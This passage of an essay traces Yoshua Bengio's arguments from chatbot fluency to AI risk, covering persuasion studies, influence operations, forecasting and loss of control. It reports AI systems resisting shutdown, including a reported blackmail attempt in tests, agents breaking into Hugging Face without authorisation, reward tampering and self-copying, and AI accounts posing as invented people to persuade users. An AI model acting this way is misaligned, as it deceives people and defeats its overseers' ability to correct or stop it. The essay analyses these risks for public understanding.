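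The more important evidence from Quattrociocchi and colleagues is a study in which people and LLMs rated the reliability of news sources. The two often agreed, but when the evidence was mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the LLMs gave confident answers. The researchers take this as a sign that the underlying processes differ. But it is also a difference in behaviour, so a better behavioural test could detect it. They add that LLMs lack persistent goals and that the mathematical results of the time mostly recombined existing techniques. The later Riemann proof makes the point about mathematics harder to defend, but it does not settle whether LLMs are reliable or have goals of their own.

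Other critics question the comparison itself. Vannacci's *Intelligenza umana e LLM* argues that human minds and language models are not directly comparable. Salvaggio's *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (2026) traces the comment's argument to functionalism, roughly the view that a mind is defined by what it does. Philosophers also disagreed in the comments on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026). Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini wrote that LLMs had reached that level more than two years earlier, and the next commenter wrote, "No, of course not."

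Part of the disagreement is about what "AGI" means. Hanna and Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that the term has no precise meaning and that companies define it to suit their financial interests. They have a point about vagueness. In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought "we're there", but neither specified a definition or a test, according to the AGI Society. Chen and colleagues define AGI as the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do. Bengio (2025), in *The future of AI*, requires more: at least human level on all cognitive tasks. A system with one serious weakness could meet Chen and colleagues' definition but not Bengio's.

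"Human level" also depends on which people and tasks researchers choose. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) proposes measuring ability and knowledge on 18 separate scales instead of comparing AI with the average person. Each level corresponds to the share of people who can do a task. For example, if that share fell tenfold with each level, one person in 1,000 could do a level-3 task. An AI could be far above most people on one scale and below them on another.

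According to Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026), Bengio said in February 2026 that AGI might not be the next big breakthrough because of AI's "jagged intelligence", and that AI can be powerful in some respects but weak in others. That fits his 2023 view that machines were still missing parts of reasoning.

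## How Bengio argued from the claim to urgent work on risk

In 2023 Bengio drew two warnings from the fluency of chatbots, often within a few sentences of each other. He warned that people could use machines that pass as human to manipulate voters, and that human-level AI might arrive before anyone knew how to control it. The two warnings need different evidence. A machine can deceive people without being intelligent, so the objections of Searle and Block do not affect the first warning. The second is weaker if a chatbot can be fluent without being close to human-level AI.

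### Machines that pose as people

Bengio made the impersonation argument in April 2023, when he explained why he had signed the pause letter. Machines can now "pretend to be human beings", he wrote, and people can misuse this ability for political purposes. He argued that work on protecting the public should start at once because laws take time to pass. In May he spoke of a danger to democracy and "to the very nature of truth", Bove (2023) reported in *Fortune*. By August he expected direct threats to the democratic process within one to three years, according to his submission to a US advisory committee on AI, *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023).

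GPT-4 did not match real people in the tests of the time, but the argument doesn't depend on that. Interrogators in a Turing test know they may be talking to a machine and try to catch it, while someone reading comments under a news story usually does neither. A propagandist can also succeed despite many failures. If a program writes to 100,000 people and 60% of them see through it, 40,000 still take it for a person.

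It is less clear that posing as a person helps change minds. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people hold short online debates with either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 received basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, it was more persuasive than the humans in 64% of the cases where the two differed. Yet people who debated GPT-4 recognised it about three times out of four, so it did not have to pass reliably as human to be persuasive.

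Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 LLMs on nearly 77,000 people in Britain for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. The LLMs persuaded people mostly by making many factual claims, and the most persuasive versions tended to be less accurate. Tailoring the message to the individual made little difference. That makes a scenario Stuart Russell described at the Senate hearing somewhat less worrying. In it, someone has an AI read everything a person has published, design a disinformation campaign for that person, and do the same for "a million people before lunch". But if people are persuaded even when they know they are talking to a machine, telling them so will protect them less than Bengio hoped.

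From late 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with their opinions. The accounts used invented identities, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor, and the researchers reported that no user voiced a suspicion that they were AI. According to a draft of the results, the accounts persuaded users at three to six times the human rate. The researchers decided not to publish after the forum's moderators made the experiment public, so the figure has had little scrutiny. Much of the advantage may have come from the invented life stories, which an honest commenter could not use.

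Real campaigns have had mixed results. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence operations (The Record, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, apparently staffed by locals who did not know whom they worked for, and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published nearly 100 articles under their names. Their AI-written social media comments seem to have attracted little attention. Those comments were the part of either campaign most like a Turing test, and the least effective. Bengio was right that propagandists would use these tools, but in these cases they gained more from fake institutions and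 documents than from machines that chat like ordinary people.

### Labels, identity checks and the right to know

In his written testimony, Bengio asked governments to ensure that users can tell when content comes from AI. He also wanted each social media and email account to belong to an identified human who had registered in person with an ID, so that AI systems could not quickly take over many accounts. According to the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he told the senators that this requirement might sound drastic but was normal in banking. He added that the penalties for "counterfeiting humans" should be at least as high as those for counterfeiting money. At the same hearing, Russell called for an "absolute right to know" whether one is interacting with a person or a machine.

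The witnesses themselves saw problems with labelling. Companies can watermark their models' output with a hidden pattern that software can detect. But Bengio pointed out that anyone can download an open model, cheaply train it to behave like a troll, and ignore the rules. His immediate remedy was for companies to stop releasing such large models. Russell warned that it is very hard to identify a short text as machine-written if its author wants to hide the fact. He favoured an encrypted store of everything a model writes, which platforms could search for a match. The store would cover a company's chatbot but not a copy of a model that someone runs privately.

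Identity checks would make it harder for one person to run a thousand accounts. They would not stop an identified person from pasting in a chatbot's text, and they would take anonymity away from people with good reasons for it, such as dissidents.

Some lawmakers have adopted a version of the right to know. Since 2019, California has prohibited people from using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further. Under Article 50, companies must design systems that talk to people so that users learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Companies must also mark synthetic content in machine-readable form, and those who publish deepfakes must disclose them. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these duties. Such rules can change how legitimate businesses behave,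 but a foreign intelligence service that is already hiding its identity is unlikely to comply.

### An earlier date for human-level AI

Bengio's argument about timing has four premises:

1. Machines mastered language much earlier than he expected.
2. Human-level AI may therefore arrive much earlier than he expected, too.
3. Making it safe could take longer than the time that is left.
4. Human-level AI that nobody can reliably control could cause a catastrophe.

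He concluded that governments and researchers had to start immediately.

Before ChatGPT, Bengio thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. In August 2023 he estimated, with 90% confidence, that it was 5 to 20 years away (2028 to 2043). Other researchers also revised their forecasts. A large 2023 survey of machine learning researchers gave a median date of 2047 for an even chance of AGI, 13 years earlier than a similar survey the year before, according to Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity's Future"*. These forecasts are not really independent support for Bengio's, because he and the other researchers were all reacting to the same few systems.

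A failed forecast does not by itself justify predicting an earlier date. If Bengio was bad at predicting AI, he should have become less certain about both how soon and how late human-level AI might arrive, and his new range could also be wrong. How much the surprising progress should have changed his forecast depends on how much more likely that progress was if human-level AI was near than if it was far away.

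An invented example shows the effect. Suppose a researcher gives a 10% chance to human-level AI arriving within 20 years. The researcher thinks that if it is that close, there is a 60% chance of seeing fluent chatbots by 2023, and that if it is further off, the chance is only 10%. Fluent chatbots then appear. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.06 / 0.15 = 40%.

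A sceptic starts from the same 10% but thinks fluent chatbots are only slightly more likely if human-level AI is near (30%) than if it is not (20%). The sceptic's new probability is 0.03 / 0.21, or about 14%. Both have seen the same chatbot and reasoned correctly, but they disagree about whether language is a large part of intelligence or a skill that machines can master separately.

LeCun was the best-known defender of the sceptic's view. In *AI And The Limits Of Language* (2022), the philosopher Jacob Browning and LeCun argued that most human knowledge is not linguistic, and that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human understanding. In a March 2023 talk, LeCun also gave a mathematical reason for doubting LLMs. If each word has a probability e of taking the answer irretrievably off course, an answer of n words is right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate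 of 1%, a 200-word answer would be right only 13% of the time. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model can't recover from them, so a model that notices and corrects its mistakes can do much better.

LeCun had doubts about LLMs, but in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) told a Senate forum that he, Hinton and LeCun all expected AGI within a few years to a few decades. LeCun mainly disagreed about how AGI would be reached and how dangerous it would be.

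Bengio based his argument on GPT-4's progress as well as his surprise at ChatGPT. GPT-4 had probably improved without a new design, which suggested that companies could make further progress just by spending more. A sceptic could answer that such gains might stop before AI reached human level.

He had also spent over two years on a method for giving neural networks system 2 abilities, and thought it might close the gap. He could weigh this evidence better than anyone else, but outsiders could not check it, and researchers are often too hopeful about their own projects.

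His last reason, which he took from Hinton, concerns what happens after AI reaches human level and does not depend on the Turing test. Bengio expected machines that used the principles of human intelligence to become superhuman automatically, because digital computers calculate exactly and can copy what one system has learned directly to another. People have to talk, and speech carries about 39 bits per second, while an ordinary one-gigabit network connection carries roughly 25 million times as much. Raw bandwidth exaggerates the advantage, since most of those bits are not useful knowledge and some research has to wait for slow physical experiments.

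### Loss of control and the need for time

Bengio's account of loss of control starts from the difference between being good at achieving goals and having good goals. In his testimony he compared giving an AI a goal to writing a contract. Nobody can list every circumstance in advance, so the other party can follow the contract's wording while defeating its purpose. An AI may likewise find a loophole in its goal, and a more capable one will find more. It may also work out that it can't achieve the goal if someone turns it off, which gives it a reason to resist being turned off.

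In his December statement Bengio described other routes. Someone might deliberately tell a powerful AI to preserve itself. An AI trained with rewards might take over the process that hands them out. Or people might give up control gradually, because organisations that let AI make decisions are faster and cheaper than those that don't. The usual answer, that someone can unplug the machine, did not reassure him, because its owners might be making too much money from it, and it might already have copied itself elsewhere.

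LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador had rejected a simpler version of this fear in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They argued that the human drive to dominate comes from evolution and that intelligence alone does not produce it. This is a good reply to stories about power-hungry robots, but the AI Bengio described needs no desire for power, only a goal that it can pursue better while it is running. In 2023 it was unknown whether real systems would pursue a goal so single-mindedly, and Bengio admitted that nobody can be very confident about dangers that researchers have not reproduced in a lab.

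Bengio had once thought it impossible to regulate or make safe a technology that did not exist yet, because he expected human-level AI to be very different from current systems. GPT-4 weakened this objection by making it more plausible that human-level AI would resemble systems that researchers could already study. The slowness of lawmaking also supports his case for urgent work. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, five years before the start date for its disclosure duties, and the shortest of Bengio's timelines is also five years.

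He asked the Senate for binding national and international rules, with independent audits and bans on systems with dangerous capabilities. He also asked for far more open research on safety and governance, and proposed a network of secure, non-profit laboratories in several countries to develop defences against rogue AI. At the hearing, he estimated that good regulation might make a rogue AI about 100 times less likely, but he did not show how he got that number.

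Bengio thought such measures could begin before forecasters agreed. He liked to recall a 1939 disagreement between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard. Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10% and thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility. Szilard thought the conservative course was to assume that it would happen and prepare. On Szilard's reasoning, the gap between 14% and 40% in the example above matters little for a cheap precaution, such as safety research, but more for an expensive one, such as halting the development of a useful technology.

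### What has happened to the missing reasoning

In his Senate testimony, Bengio said researchers could be close to a breakthrough on the parts of reasoning that AI still lacked. About 14 months later, OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model. Such a model writes out a long chain of steps before it answers, and can go back when a step fails. OpenAI trained o1 to do this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives rewards for success. Bengio had testified that governments should strictly regulate or even ban this method for highly advanced AI until there was clear evidence of its safety, because it can give a system goals that nobody intended.

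Wiblin (2026) recalls that o1 and its successor o3 made many people expect transformative AI soon, but that later in 2025 forecasts became longer than they had been before reasoning models existed. Progress then exceeded some of the cautious predictions. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, estimates how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model can complete half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR forecaster put this figure at about five hours of software work for Claude Opus 4.5. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026, but the forecaster's own predictions already looked much too conservative a month after they were made. In November 2026 the Lean community certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge had found with Claude, so it is no longer plausible that LLMs cannot reason well enough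 for difficult intellectual work.

AI models remain much better at some tasks than others. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that AI can handle software tasks about 20 times as long as those in METR's tests if the results are easy to check. A model can try again whenever a program fails a test, but there is no such test for a vague request or a question of judgment. Models are also unreliable in a way that better reasoning may not fix. Fortune (2026) reports that, in tests, Anthropic's Claude has tried to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down.

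### Bengio's position in 2026

Bengio now relies more on what AI systems have done than on how human they seem. In *AI Is at a Turning Point* (2026), he called recent cybersecurity incidents a "real-world preview" of losing control. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that can take actions on their own, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face without authorisation, according to RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026). The break-in is much more direct evidence for his warning than a chatbot's fluency. It shows that AI agents can take serious actions nobody asked for, but not that people would be unable to stop them.

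Bengio is still unsure about dates. In January 2026 he said that AI could be doing most human tasks within five years, but that progress could be slower if the technology reaches unexpected limits, according to Business Today's *Human-Level AI In Just 5 Years?* (2026).

His view of the main danger has changed. In an interview that Rob Wiblin recorded in April 2026, Bengio said he thought a small group using AI to build a worldwide dictatorship was probably more likely than people accidentally losing control of AI. His reasons were that AI is becoming "really good at persuasion", which would help such a group shape public opinion, and that he now sees a way to prevent accidental loss of control.

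He calls this approach Scientist AI, and he founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop it. Current LLMs first learn to imitate what people write and then to produce answers that people reward, and Bengio thinks both stages can give them hidden goals. A Scientist AI would instead learn to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Its training data would separate established facts from things people said. If many people write that the Earth is flat, it should conclude that they hold a false belief. Such a system could first check the actions of other AIs and block those likely to cause harm. Bengio thinks developers could later turn it into an agent by asking it which actions would achieve a goal safely.

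Commenters on the interview doubted that this would be enough. One argued that a system that only answers questions would lose to a rival that acts directly, in war or in business. Another expected many people to skip the safety questions and ask the system how to build something more powerful. Bengio agrees that safe designs will not help if companies and countries can ignore them. His most urgent request to AI companies is that they stop designing new AI systems with AI they cannot trust.

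In September 2026 Canada and Germany jointly awarded LawZero 300 million Canadian dollars. A week later, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio called for licences for the most advanced AI, mandatory liability insurance, and a requirement that companies prove to independent experts that a system is safe before training or releasing it. He did not mention the Turing test.

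Bengio told Wiblin that even a 1% chance of something going "really, really bad" was unacceptable to him. If a risk that small is unacceptable, his case for precaution no longer depends on human-level AI being near, or even likely. But governments cannot use the 1% figure alone to decide how much to give up to reduce the risk. They also need estimates of how soon the danger might come and how much each measure would help.
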